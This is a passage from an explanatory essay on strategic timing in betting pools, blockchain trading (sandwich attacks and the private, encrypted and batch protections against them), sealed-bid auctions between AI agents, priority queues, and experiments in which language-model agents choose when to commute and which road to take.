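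The rule accounts for much more of the decline in spring. Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* covers February 11 to May 28 (handle is the total amount staked). The programs' stakes fell by 48.4 percent and everyone else's by 2.6 percent, while the national market shrank by 3.4 percent. The article also gives 3.4 percent as the fall in NYRA's total, but this cannot be right. If the programs had supplied about 21 percent of the money, their decline alone would have cut the total by 10 percent. Adding everyone else's decline brings the fall to about 12 percent, a little more than the 8 to 10 percent O'Rourke mentioned. The rule could therefore explain about 10 of the 12 points, assuming the teams would otherwise have bet as much as before.

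By summer, other bettors were staking more. The table compares each period in 2026 with the same period in 2025.

| | Programs' stakes | Other stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11 to May 28 | −48.4% | −2.6% | about −12% |
| Belmont Stakes festival, five days in June | −44.7% | +12.7% | +1.1% |
| First half of the Saratoga summer meeting | −29.0% | +6.8% | −0.4% |

The festival figures come from TDN's *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026), and the Saratoga figures from Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026), by the professional bettor Jonathan Stettin. Betting on the whole Saratoga meeting reached a record $905.4 million, 3.5 percent more than in 2025, although the programs bet about 29 percent less.

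Stettin welcomes the limits but asks how NYRA classifies a known computer team that slows to six bets per second. If NYRA counts those bets as ordinary, some of the growth in ordinary betting is just computer teams' money reclassified. A team might also give up its rebate and bet through an ordinary account when it expects a large enough profit. This problem doesn't affect the total, which shows that Saratoga could lose more than a quarter of its computer betting and still set a record. The total doesn't show that the limits attracted the extra money, because weather, the quality of the races and the number of horses also affect betting.

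### Did the limits calm the odds?

NYRA compared the same tracks before and after the change, without a control group. Its baseline was one winter month. If the pools were larger in spring, a late bet of the same size would have moved the odds less even without the rule.

The timing makes a purely seasonal explanation unlikely. Two races on the day before the limits began had volatility ratings above 12. O'Rourke said volatility fell by 45 to 50 percent in the first few weeks and then held steady, whereas a seasonal effect should have appeared gradually. The limits also directly restricted the kind of betting that causes late swings. They probably caused much of the fall, but one before-and-after comparison cannot show how much.

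Exacta pools at other tracks could have provided a comparison. Del Mar in California introduced a two-minute cutoff for its win pool during its 2025 summer meeting, and Santa Anita has a similar one, but neither covers exactas. If NYRA had published the same index for those tracks' exacta pools, a fall in New York alone would have been much stronger evidence. NYRA's Jack Jeziorski said only that January's 5.95 was fairly typical of the industry.

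Some of the late money now arrives earlier, which makes the board a better guide to the final payout, but some has disappeared. Both changes could help explain why the odds became calmer. In Japan, Hanyu and colleagues found that late changes in the odds carried information about which horses were underpriced. If the same is true in New York, losing some of this money could make the odds steadier but less accurate. The index can't be used to separate the two effects because it measures how much the odds move and doesn't include race results.

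Slower bettors, including some who bet enough to move the odds themselves, now have the advantage of betting last. They can see the programs' money and respond, but only if they can read the pool quickly. NYRA has been working on a data feed and public dashboards to help them. Horseshoe Indianapolis, another track, lets the programs bet late but displays "probable odds", a forecast of the final odds based on betting trends, so that bettors can allow for late money before it arrives.

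### The bettors' lawsuit

Ordinary bettors can't tell from steadier odds whether they are losing less. To see how the programs can cost them money, suppose bettors stake 100 dollars in total, 20 of them from programs, and the operator keeps 20. If the programs pick well enough to get back 18 dollars, the others get back 62 of the 80 they staked, so they lose 22.5 percent instead of 20. The programs lose 10 percent before rebates, so they profit if their rebate exceeds 10 percent of their stakes. If their share of the stakes falls to 12.5 percent and they still lose 10 percent before rebates, the others' loss falls to about 21.4 percent.

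Ryan Dickey, a Colorado resident who used to bet about 100 dollars a week, sued over these losses in federal court in New York in October 2025. He sued under a 1970 racketeering law that Congress originally aimed at the Mafia. The defendants include NYRA, the track owners Churchill Downs and The Stronach Group, and companies that process bets or serve computer teams. Stronach's racing business owns 80 percent of one of these companies, Elite Turf Club, and NYRA owns the other 20 percent, according to a letter in the California Horse Racing Board's *Computer Assisted Wagering*.

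Dickey and six other bettors filed their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in February, adding consumer-protection claims under the laws of seven states. They argue that the tracks advertise neutral pools while giving a few customers better prices, faster access and more information, and that late computer betting makes the displayed odds "false". According to the complaint, Elite told California's regulator that its customers raise ordinary bettors' effective deduction by 2.5 percent. If this means percentage points, the increase is the same as in the example above. The plaintiffs also treat the limits at NYRA and Santa Anita as an admission of harm.

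TDN's *Two Sides Spar in CAW Lawsuit* describes the defendants' replies. Churchill Downs and its bet-processing company argue that odds change in every parimutuel pool, so a late change does not make the earlier odds false. The Stronach companies argue that computer teams have the same data as everyone else and "simply crunch it differently", and they compare rebates to a free room at a Las Vegas hotel. NYRA denies any part in a racketeering enterprise. The claim about equal data is hard to reconcile with NYRA's plan to add live data to its public dashboards, which still offered only historical data in May 2026.

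The tracks' limits are weaker evidence of harm than the plaintiffs suggest. The limits show that NYRA thought late swings were driving customers away, which could be true even if those customers lost no extra money. Elite's reported figure is more relevant because it concerns losses, but it is an average. In the earlier pool, the program's 285 dollars lowered the payout on the horse it backed and raised the payout on every other horse by almost 3 percent. An ordinary bettor who won on one of those other horses would have gained from the program's bet.

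To prove individual losses, the plaintiffs would need detailed betting records. They would also have to show how other people would have bet if the programs had not bet. Dickey says the records would allow him to calculate the losses precisely. The defendants objected that producing the records would be burdensome and could expose trade secrets. On February 20, 2026, Judge Joan Azrack halted evidence-gathering without giving a reason.

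In September 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the seven bettors cannot show that the alleged scheme caused them any identifiable loss (Conneller, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*). At the time of Conneller's report, the judge had not ruled on the request, and the case was still a proposed class action.

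## Blockchain trades that others can see before they execute

Someone who bets on a horse has to worry about later bets, and traders on a blockchain can also lose to people who see their waiting order and trade ahead of it.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Transactions are added in blocks, which are proposed by computers called validators. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, an ordinary transaction spreads across the network and waits in the mempool until a validator includes it in a block. The mempool is a collection of pending transactions that anyone can read. The sender has already committed by this point, and although they can try to replace the transaction with a new one that offers a higher fee, the original may go through first.

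*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) showed how trading bots exploit this delay. A bot that spots a profitable opportunity offers a higher fee so that its transaction executes first. Other bots often spot the same opportunity and outbid it. In one contest, two bots pushed the fee up by about 15 percent in 1.7 seconds.

### What a trade placed ahead of yours can cost

Many blockchain exchanges are automated market makers, programs that trade with users out of a pool of two tokens. The price depends on the pool's holdings when the trade executes, which may have changed since the trader sent the order. In a common design, every trade must leave the product of the two token amounts unchanged.

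Suppose a pool holds 1,000 X and 1,000 Y, charges no fees, and must keep the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. A trader who sells 100 X brings the pool to 1,100 X. The pool must then hold 1,000,000/1,100, or 909.1 Y, so it pays out 90.9 Y. If someone else sells 100 X first, the trader receives only 75.8 Y for the same order.

An attacker can arrange this deliberately and then reverse their own trade, in what traders call a sandwich attack.

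| Trade | X in the pool afterwards | Y in the pool afterwards | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sells 100 X | 1,100 | 909.1 | Attacker receives 90.9 Y |
| Trader sells 100 X | 1,200 | 833.3 | Trader receives 75.8 Y |
| Attacker buys back 100 X | 1,100 | 909.1 | Attacker pays 75.8 Y |

The attacker ends up with the same amount of X and about 15 Y more, which is exactly what the trader lost. The attacker doesn't need to know what either token is worth. They choose their move after seeing the trader's but execute it first, so they have the advantages of moving both first and second.

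*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a case from May 10, 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ETH, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. An attacker bought RATO for 1.587 ETH immediately before the trade and sold it for 1.642 ETH immediately after, gaining about 130 dollars before fees. The trader received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, about 6 percent less.

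### Price limits as conditional commitments

Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the pool would pay less, the trade fails and the trader keeps their tokens. The order is therefore a kind of conditional commitment that ordinary betting pools don't allow. The exchange can check the condition because it executes orders one at a time.

Suppose the trader in the example demands at least 90 Y. An attacker who first sells more than about 5.3 X will make the order fail, leaving nothing to exploit. By selling exactly that much, the attacker reduces the trader's proceeds to 90 Y and takes the other 0.9. The limit caps the trader's loss, but it is also a published reservation price, from which the attacker can work out how much they can take.

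A tighter limit leaves less for an attacker to take, but it makes the trade fail more often because it applies whether an attack or ordinary trading moved the price. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an ordinary seller of 10 X trades first, which would reduce the trader's proceeds to 89.2 Y. If that happens, the trade fails with a limit of 90 Y but still goes through with a limit of 89 Y.

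If an attacker exploits every order, the trader gains 1 Y from the tighter limit in four cases out of five, and the trade fails in the fifth. The tighter limit is worth using if a failure costs less than 4 Y. That cost includes any worse price on the next attempt and the transaction fee, which Ethereum charges even for failed trades. If attackers exploit only one order in ten, a failure must cost less than 0.4 Y.

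### How much attackers take

Daian and colleagues found that bots had made at least $6 million on Ethereum by early 2019, counting only transactions that were certain to profit, in which a bot bought tokens and resold them at a higher price. One such opportunity arose when someone offered ten times the market price, apparently by mistyping an order. The figure measures the bots' revenue from these trades, and doesn't show how much ordinary traders lost to people trading ahead of them.

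Researchers have since counted sandwich attacks directly. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* gives an average of more than 4,400 a day on Ethereum between October 2022 and September 2024.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements, covering six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. It reports 1.79 million attacks on orders in Ethereum's public mempool. But traders were leaving the public mempool, and its share of Ethereum's token swaps fell from 60 percent to under 20 percent, so the paper concentrates on orders that had some protection. Either the sender had submitted them privately or the blockchain limited who could see or overtake them.

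| Blockchain | Attacks on protected orders | Bots | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | none |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | none |

They counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 attacks and profited from at least 60 percent of them. This rule misses small attackers, but it also excludes people who happened to buy and sell around someone else's order. Such coincidences are common. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base and Arbitrum, and concluded that most sandwich-like patterns there were not attacks. The median profit was close to zero.

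Attackers' profits can also understate traders' losses. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) reports 2,932 attacks on private Ethereum orders in November and December 2024, in which traders lost $409,237 and attackers made $293,786. The median loss was $26.85. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks, partly because gaps in the public data had made some public orders look private. The reported total loss is therefore probably too high, though the gaps should have distorted the median less.

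### Private submission and the people who still see the order

An Ethereum trader can avoid the mempool by sending an order straight to builders, the specialists who assemble most blocks, but the builders can still read it. Every protection that Heimbach and colleagues studied requires the trader to rely on someone else.

| Protection | Blockchain | What the trader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel to builders | Ethereum | The builders |
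| Auction of the right to trade immediately afterwards | Ethereum | The auction's operator and bidders |
| One central computer that orders all trades | Base, Arbitrum | Whoever runs that computer |
| Orders that go only to the next few validators | Solana, Monad | Those validators |
| Public orders, executed first come, first served | Tron | The ordering rule |

A large trade often moves a pool's price away from prices elsewhere, so whoever trades next can profit from the difference. Auctions of the right to trade next exist to return part of that profit to the original trader. But the bidders have to learn something about the order, and someone who knows enough can sandwich it. Heimbach and colleagues traced 63 percent of the victims of attacks on private Ethereum orders to at least one such auction.

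A bidder who watches both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker can learn more about an order than either auction reveals alone. MEV-Share publishes selected details of an order, along with a scrambled version of its identifying code. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and removes the price limit. The bidder can scramble each code from MEVBlocker in the same way and look for a match in MEV-Share. A match shows that the order is real and may add details that MEVBlocker left out. Of the victims traced to an auction, 28 percent appeared in both of these, and 62 percent appeared in Blink, which shows complete orders to bidders it has approved. Some victims are in both groups. These figures show only where an attacker could have seen the orders.

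Heimbach and colleagues also ruled out a profitable follow-up trade for 62 percent of the victims they tested. They suggest that auctions stop showing bidders such orders, because doing so exposes the trader with little prospect of a rebate.

Private orders can also become public by accident. Validators sometimes broadcast a block that the network then discards, usually because it arrived too late. Anyone can read the private orders inside it before they go into a later block. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 orders exposed this way.

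On Solana, attacks clustered in the blocks of certain validators until early 2025, and large investors responded by withdrawing the funds they had placed with those validators. The clustering faded, but attackers still made about 20,000 attacks a day. Victims increasingly used the same few trading applications. One of these, Axiom, had put a "don't front-run" marker on 98.5 percent of the attacked orders its users placed after the marker became available. The marker covers only one of the routes by which orders reach validators.

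Some validators may still be selling an early look at orders. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports allegations by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs that validators sell this for about $1,000 a month or more.

On Base, one attacker apparently predicted sales without needing to see the orders. Three wallets sold similar amounts about every two minutes, more than 230 times in total, and the attacker's bot placed its trades in the blocks around each sale. An attacker can therefore predict the trades of an agent that follows a fixed schedule, even if the agent's orders stay secret.

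Private submission still seems to have helped on Ethereum. Attackers hit public orders almost 60 times as often as private ones, even though the public share of trading shrank to less than a fifth. Attacks on private orders were also less precise. The attacker's first trade typically landed 58 transactions before the victim's, rather than directly in front of it. Of these attacks, 92 percent made a profit before fees, compared with 99 percent in the public mempool. People who submit privately may make different kinds of trades, so the protection may not account for the whole difference.

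### Encrypting orders until their place is fixed

Encryption could reduce the need to trust whoever handles a trade. In *On the limits of encrypted mempools*, Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach describe a network that has to settle the order of transactions without knowing what they contain. The trader broadcasts an encrypted transaction, and the network fixes its position before anyone decrypts and executes it.

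One way to hide orders is to encrypt them and divide the decryption key among a committee so that, for example, any seven of its ten members can decrypt an order but six cannot. An attacker outside the committee can't read an order's price limit or tell whether the order is worth sandwiching. A price limit is still useful, because other people's hidden orders may execute first and change the terms the trader gets.

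If enough committee members collude, they can read orders early and sell what they learn. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) shows that the damage depends on how the system creates its keys. In some designs, a leak exposes a single batch of orders, but in Shutter, which is already in use, a leak of enough long-term key shares exposes every batch until the committee generates new keys.

Encryption also leaves some information visible. Aptos' *Encrypted Pending Transactions* says that observers of the Aptos blockchain may still see who sent an order, what fee they offered and when it expires. An attacker who knows how a wallet is usually used could guess the rest. The trading application could also leak the order before encrypting it.

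A validator may be able to expose an encrypted order without executing it. zkSecurity describes a validator who proposes a block, fills it with computation-heavy transactions and puts the target order near the end. The network decrypts the order, but the block has no room left to execute it, so the trade doesn't happen and the trader's intention is now public.

Delayed decryption also affects useful trading. Arbitrageurs, who bring a pool's price back into line with other markets, cannot respond to an order until they can read it, which may reduce the rebates that traders now receive. Heimbach and colleagues describe an alternative in which bidders' programs read orders inside secure hardware that restricts what the programs can pass on, but traders then have to trust the hardware.

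### Commit–reveal and traders who never reveal

Commit–reveal hides an order without needing a committee. The trader first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the order and a secret random number called a nonce. Nobody can work out the order from the hash, but once the trader publishes the order and the nonce, anyone can check that they produce the same hash. If the hash were computed from the order alone, a rival could hash every likely order, from "sell 1 X" to "sell 1,000 X", and look for a match.

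The exchange stops accepting hashes before anyone reveals an order, so a newcomer cannot respond to the orders' contents. But traders who have already submitted a hash can still choose whether to reveal. Suppose a trader commits to buying a token for 100 dollars, and before the reveal the market price moves to 110 or 90 with equal probability. A trader who reveals only after a rise gains 5 dollars on average. One who also commits to selling the token for 100 dollars can reveal only the profitable order and gain 10 dollars either way.

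The hash fixes what the trader can reveal but does not make them go through with the trade. An exchange can require a deposit and keep it if the trader doesn't reveal the order. In this example, any deposit above 10 dollars per order makes revealing a losing order cheaper than abandoning it, and makes submitting opposite orders unprofitable. If prices can move further, the deposit has to be larger, which ties up more money and costs honest traders more when their connection fails.

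Traders who reveal last also see what everyone else has revealed before deciding whether to reveal their own orders. Unless the deposit is large enough, this gives them back the late-move advantage that sealed orders were meant to remove. A committee that decrypts all the orders together avoids this, because no trader can hold an order back.

### One price for every order in a batch

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a different remedy for stock exchanges. An exchange would collect sealed orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them all at one price, instead of executing orders continuously. Being a thousandth of a second faster would then rarely help a trader, and traders would have to compete on price.

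Suppose the trader and the attacker each sell 100 X in the same batch to the pool of 1,000 X and 1,000 Y. The pool pays 166.7 Y for the 200 X, so each gets 83.3 Y. The trader loses 7.6 Y instead of 15.2, and the attacker can't get a better price by going first.

The attacker can still buy back 100 X in the next batch for 75.8 Y if nobody else trades, making a profit of 7.6 Y. A single price therefore only halves the loss in this example. Sealing the orders makes the attack risky, because the attacker must sell without knowing what the trader will do. If the hidden order is a purchase, the price will rise and the attacker will lose money when buying back.

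Sealing the orders also lets informed traders place them early without revealing what they know, whereas informed bettors in betting pools wait until the last moment to hide it. A trader who waits may still pick up news from elsewhere.

### What blockchains had adopted by late 2026

Private submission is by far the most common protection on Ethereum. Traders there also use batch trading, through an exchange run by CoW Protocol, one of the organisations behind MEVBlocker.

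Encrypted orders are available on Aptos's main network, but they cost more. Aptos doubles the minimum fee rate and adds a fixed charge for decryption. In its example, a small transfer costs seven times as much with encryption, though the total is only about a thousandth of an APT, the network's currency. The fixed charge matters less for larger transactions.

Ethereum has not adopted encryption for pending transactions. *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) proposed a design called LUCID, which hides transactions until the network has fixed their schedule. The earlier *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* aimed to bring users back to the public mempool by keeping their orders encrypted there until a block includes them. Both were candidates for Hegotá, a future upgrade.

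In *h is for hardness*, some Ethereum developers objected that LUCID was too new, that few blockchains run encrypted mempools at scale, and that every such system they knew of leaked substantial information about transactions. They said they would reconsider it for a later upgrade after 6 to 12 months of discussion and prototyping. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) rated 62 proposals for Hegotá, and neither encrypted design was among them.

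The Foundation expects Hegotá to include a proposal that would let a transaction check its own results before taking effect. A trader, or an agent acting for one, could then make the whole transaction conditional on those results, instead of only setting a minimum payment from one exchange, as a price limit does.

### Sealed bids in messages between AI agents

AI agents that bid against one another need similar protection, even if they don't use a blockchain. Many could communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets agents from different organisations delegate tasks and negotiate. A2A specifies how agents exchange messages but has no rules to keep bids secret or stop agents from changing them.

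In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (August 2026) proposed adding such rules as an optional extension. In their sealed-bid auction, a bidder sends the auctioneer its bid and a commitment hash. An intermediary program keeps other bidders from seeing the bid before the auction closes. The bidder then sends the amount again with its nonce, and the program checks both against the hash, so the bidder cannot lower its bid undetected after learning more. For a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

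They tested the auction with two language models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, both much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They ran 30 auctions with each model, assigning three copies of it values of 40, 65 and 90 for an item. The copy with the highest value won every time. Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90, the bid recommended in theory. The smaller model's winning bid ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 only once. These results do not show whether the rules would hold up against an agent or auctioneer trying to cheat.

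The first message contains the bid itself, so the auctioneer can exploit it. In the tested auction, the winner should pay 65, but an auctioneer working for the seller could see the bid of 90, add a fake bid of 89 and charge the winner 89. The hash prevents the bidder from changing its bid but does not prevent the auctioneer from adding a fake one.

Bidders could instead send only the hash before the close and reveal the amount afterwards. The auctioneer would then have to submit any fake bids without knowing the real ones. But the proposal has no rule for bidders who never reveal, so the auctioneer could submit hashes of fake bids at 70, 80 and 89, wait for the real bidders to reveal, and then reveal only the 89. To prevent this, the protocol would need to require a deposit with every hash, held by someone other than the auctioneer and large enough that forfeiting the deposits on the other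 two fake bids costs more than the 24 gained from the higher price.

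## Queues in which later arrivals change the wait

In a first-come, first-served line, nobody who arrives after you can make you wait longer. If the operator also sells priority, later customers can pay to go ahead of you, much as blockchain traders can offer a higher fee to trade first. Your wait then depends on how many later customers buy priority.

Hassin and Haviv (2003), in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, work out what priority is worth when customers can't see the line before they decide. Customers arrive at random at an average rate of λ, and a single server can serve them at an average rate of μ, with service times that vary. A priority customer goes ahead of every ordinary customer, even one already being served.

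Suppose a share s of customers buy priority. Ordinary customers never delay them, so they wait only for one another. They arrive at rate sλ, and a standard formula puts their expected time from arrival to departure at 1/(μ − sλ). Selling priority changes the order of service but not the amount of work, so the average over all customers is still 1/(μ − λ), as in an ordinary line. If ordinary customers expect to spend a time W, then

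s/(μ − sλ) + (1 − s)W = 1/(μ − λ),

which gives W = μ/((μ − λ)(μ − sλ)). Subtracting the priority customers' time leaves the saving from buying priority:

λ/((μ − λ)(μ − sλ)).

The table shows the expected times in minutes when the server can handle one customer a minute and 0.8 arrive.

| Share who buy priority | Time with priority | Time without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 4 |
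| 50% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| All | 5 | 25 | 20 |

In this model, the saving from buying priority always grows as more customers buy it. Each priority customer has fewer ordinary customers to overtake, which reduces the saving, but an ordinary customer can expect more later arrivals to go ahead of them, which increases the saving by a larger amount.

Suppose the price of priority is worth 10 minutes of waiting to each customer. Priority saves a customer 4 minutes if nobody else buys it and 20 minutes if everybody else does, so in either case the best response is to do the same as the others. Nobody buying and everybody buying are both equilibria, as they are at any price between 4 and 20 minutes. In a third equilibrium, exactly 75 percent buy and the saving equals the price, but it is unstable because a few extra buyers would make buying the better choice for everyone.

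Customers are worst off when they all buy. Each then spends 5 minutes in the queue, the same as if nobody had bought, and also pays the equivalent of 10 minutes. At a price below 4, buying is the best response whatever the others do, so everyone pays without shortening their average wait.

The two outcomes depend on customers continuing to arrive. Hassin and Haviv contrast them with a model by Murali Agastya in which everyone is already present. Suppose 11 people are waiting, each needs a minute, and the server picks at random within each class. If the other ten are ordinary customers, buying priority reduces your expected wait from 5 minutes to zero. If the other ten have priority, buying it reduces your expected wait from 10 minutes to 5. The saving is 5 minutes either way, so you don't need to predict what the others will do.

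### Buying without knowing who else will

An agent that can't tell which outcome will prevail can compare how much it would lose from each possible mistake. At a price of 10, buying when nobody else does leaves it the equivalent of 6 minutes worse off than not buying. Not buying when everybody else does leaves it 10 minutes worse off than buying. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that everybody else will buy and otherwise nobody will, it expects priority to save 4 + 16q minutes, so it should buy at that price if q is more than 3/8. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it should buy at any price below 12.

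Buying also works as insurance against a long wait. With the price converted to minutes and added to the wait, the agent's expected total is between 11 and 15 minutes if it buys and between 5 and 25 if it doesn't.

This advice suits one agent among strangers. If most customers use copies of the same agent, the copies will all reason alike and buy priority, and each will lose the equivalent of 15 minutes instead of 5. If the copies make up 80 percent of the line and their developer has them all decline, each can expect to spend about 6 minutes in the queue even if all the remaining customers buy priority. No single copy would gain by buying it, since priority would save less than 5 minutes at a price equivalent to 10. An agent has less need to guess what others will do if it can find out what share of recent customers bought priority.

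Hassin and Haviv's *Equilibrium Threshold Strategies* (1997) models customers who see how many people are present before deciding whether to buy priority, and can't change their minds afterwards. In equilibrium, they usually buy only if they find at least a certain number of people in the system. They can already see whom they would overtake, so they only have to predict how many later customers will overtake them. Each customer should be more willing to buy priority when others are more willing to buy it.

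With the same arrival rate and a price of 10, their formulas give two equilibria in pure strategies, with thresholds of two and three people. A customer who finds two people ahead can buy priority at a total expected cost of 11 minutes. Staying ordinary has an expected cost of 12.8 minutes if later customers use a threshold of two, and 10.0 if they use a threshold of three. In both equilibria, the customer should buy with three or more people ahead and should not buy with one or none. An agent therefore needs to predict later customers' choices only when it finds exactly two people ahead. At higher prices, this queue can have up to five equilibrium thresholds.

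### Choosing when to arrive

Even in a first-come, first-served line, people who choose when to arrive don't know how many others will get there before them. *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (Haviv and Ravner, 2020) credits Amihai Glazer and Refael Hassin with the first model, published in 1983, in which the pattern of arrivals at a queue is an equilibrium.

The customers can't all arrive at the same time in equilibrium. Suppose ten people each need one minute of service and all plan to arrive when the doors open at noon, with ties broken at random. Each expects to wait 4.5 minutes. Anyone who came a second earlier would wait only a second, so each has a reason to deviate from the plan. The same is true of any other shared arrival time.

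Customers spread out until every arrival time they use has the same expected wait. The first customer arrives w minutes before opening and waits exactly w minutes. Until the doors open, others arrive at the rate the server can handle them, so someone who comes a minute later waits a minute less for the doors to open but has an extra minute's work ahead of them. After opening, new arrivals on average replace the customers who leave, so the expected length of the line stays the same.

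Suppose an office expects 60 customers, serves one a minute, and admits people for 40 minutes. The first customers arrive about 20 minutes before it opens, and everyone expects to wait about 20 minutes, whenever they arrive.

An appointment system would avoid most of this waiting, but it may cost too much to run. Glazer and Hassin suggested a cheaper remedy: serve the people present at opening in random order, so that coming earlier no longer improves anyone's place.

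Serving the latest arrival first gives people an even stronger reason not to come early. *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue* (Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal, 2014) studies three players who choose when to arrive at a server that takes one person per period. Suppose a player's payoff falls by 1 for each period's delay in getting served and by another 2 for each period spent in line. If the players arrive in periods 0, 1 and 2, nobody waits in line, and the last player's payoff falls by 2.

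Under first-come, first-served, the last player would do better by moving to period 0. Half the time this player would be served at once, and otherwise in period 1 at a cost of 3, for an average cost of 1.5. If the server instead takes the latest arrival first, a player who moves to period 0 and loses the tie is served after the period-1 arrival. The average cost is then 3, so the last player stays in period 2, and the arrangement without a queue is an equilibrium.

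In Breinbjerg and colleagues' experiment, people didn't behave quite as this theory predicts. The order of service affected when participants came, but serving the latest arrival first did not produce significantly better results than the other rules, and participants considered it the least fair. Under every rule they arrived later than in equilibrium, which shortened the queues and left them better off than predicted.

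### How groups of twenty time their arrivals

Larger groups come closer to equilibrium. In *Equilibrium play in single-server queues with endogenously determined arrival times* (2004), Rapoport, Stein and colleagues had 20 people repeatedly choose when to join a first-come, first-served queue. Service took a fixed time, and nobody could arrive before opening. Players earned a reward if they were served before closing, minus a cost for every minute they waited. Anyone who joined had to stay until they were served or the facility closed.

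In *Batch Queues with Choice of Arrivals*, Stein, Rapoport and colleagues (2004) tested an equilibrium in which every player picks an arrival time at random, using the same probabilities. The group's arrivals fitted these probabilities well, but individuals' choices did not. In this experiment and its follow-up, a few people kept to almost the same arrival time throughout, others switched in almost every round, and the rest fell in between. Switching became less common with experience.

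The follow-up, Seale, Parco and colleagues' *Joining a Queue or Staying Out* (2005), also used groups of 20, but let players arrive before opening and paid them for staying out. After each round, some groups learned what everyone had done, and some groups faced a service time so long that not everyone could avoid waiting. The equilibrium again described group behavior well, except when congestion was unavoidable and players got no information about the others.

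Players may end up near the equilibrium without calculating it. In *Entry Times in Queues with Endogenous Arrivals*, Bearden, Rapoport and Seale (2005) found that a simple model of learning from rewards accounted for most of the results, both the steady pattern in the group and the differences between individuals.

Stein and colleagues' own experiment shows how much a group can lose by competing for places. Twenty passengers want to board a ferry that leaves at noon and holds 14. Passengers lose 40 points for joining the queue and 4 for each minute they wait, and they earn 340 for boarding. Those who stay out earn 60.

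If passengers can't leave the queue once they join, then in equilibrium each one arrives at 11:05 with a probability of about 70 percent and stays out with a probability of about 24 percent, with the remaining 6 percent or so spread over the last quarter of an hour. Someone who arrives at 11:05 loses 220 points by waiting and so needs a 94 percent chance of a seat to do as well as by staying out, compared with only 29 percent for someone who arrives at noon and loses no points by waiting.

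Everyone therefore expects 60 points, no more than they would earn by staying at home. If the passengers could agree that 14 would turn up at noon, each of those 14 would earn 300. In the experiment, groups approached the equilibrium with practice, whether or not players learned what the others had done, but individuals again did not follow the equilibrium probabilities.

### Language models choosing when to leave for work

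Drivers who choose when to set out face a similar problem. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 language-model agents commuting for 40 days. The journey took 30 minutes, plus any wait at a bottleneck that let through one car a minute, and work started at 9:00. The agents wanted to avoid travelling (weighted 3 per minute), arriving early (1 per minute) and arriving late (10 per minute).

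In the last ten days, 97 percent of departures fell between 8:00 and 8:15. The share of late arrivals had dropped from over 40 percent to 16 percent. Arrivals were spread fairly evenly from about 8:30 to 9:07. Liu and colleagues note that this is close to the theoretical benchmark of 8:24 to 9:04.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a busy bottleneck releases cars at an even pace however they bunch up behind it. In the standard equilibrium for these numbers, departures run from about 7:54 to 8:34, and only a little over half of them fall between 8:00 and 8:15. The agents left much closer together. If they spread out evenly over those 15 minutes, the last one queued for about 25 minutes and reached work at about 9:10. It could have avoided the queue and the lateness by leaving just before 8:00.

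Liu and colleagues also wrote some of the behaviour into the prompts, telling the agents to be reluctant to change their habits and to remember that others would be adjusting too. Without the reminder about others, the agents tended to leave earlier and earlier. The experiment therefore can't show whether language models would work out good timing for themselves, and there seems to be no cleaner test of when they join a queue.

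### A warning that kept AI agents on the crowded road

The best recent experiment tests which road agents take, not when they leave. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, a daily choice between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers choose a road, the trip takes each of them 20 + 80n/N minutes. If the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes and nobody can gain by switching.

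All the agents chose a road at the same time. Each knew which roads it had taken on the previous five days and how long each trip took, and was instructed in its prompt to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues varied the message the agents received each morning and ran each version ten times, for 60 days per run.

| Morning message | Typical travel time | What the agents did |
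|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes | Swung between the roads, less sharply |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96 percent used the same road |

The rush that the warning predicted did not happen, apparently because the agents expected it and stayed away from the emptier road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This split is therefore not an equilibrium, yet it lasted for all 100 days when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs.

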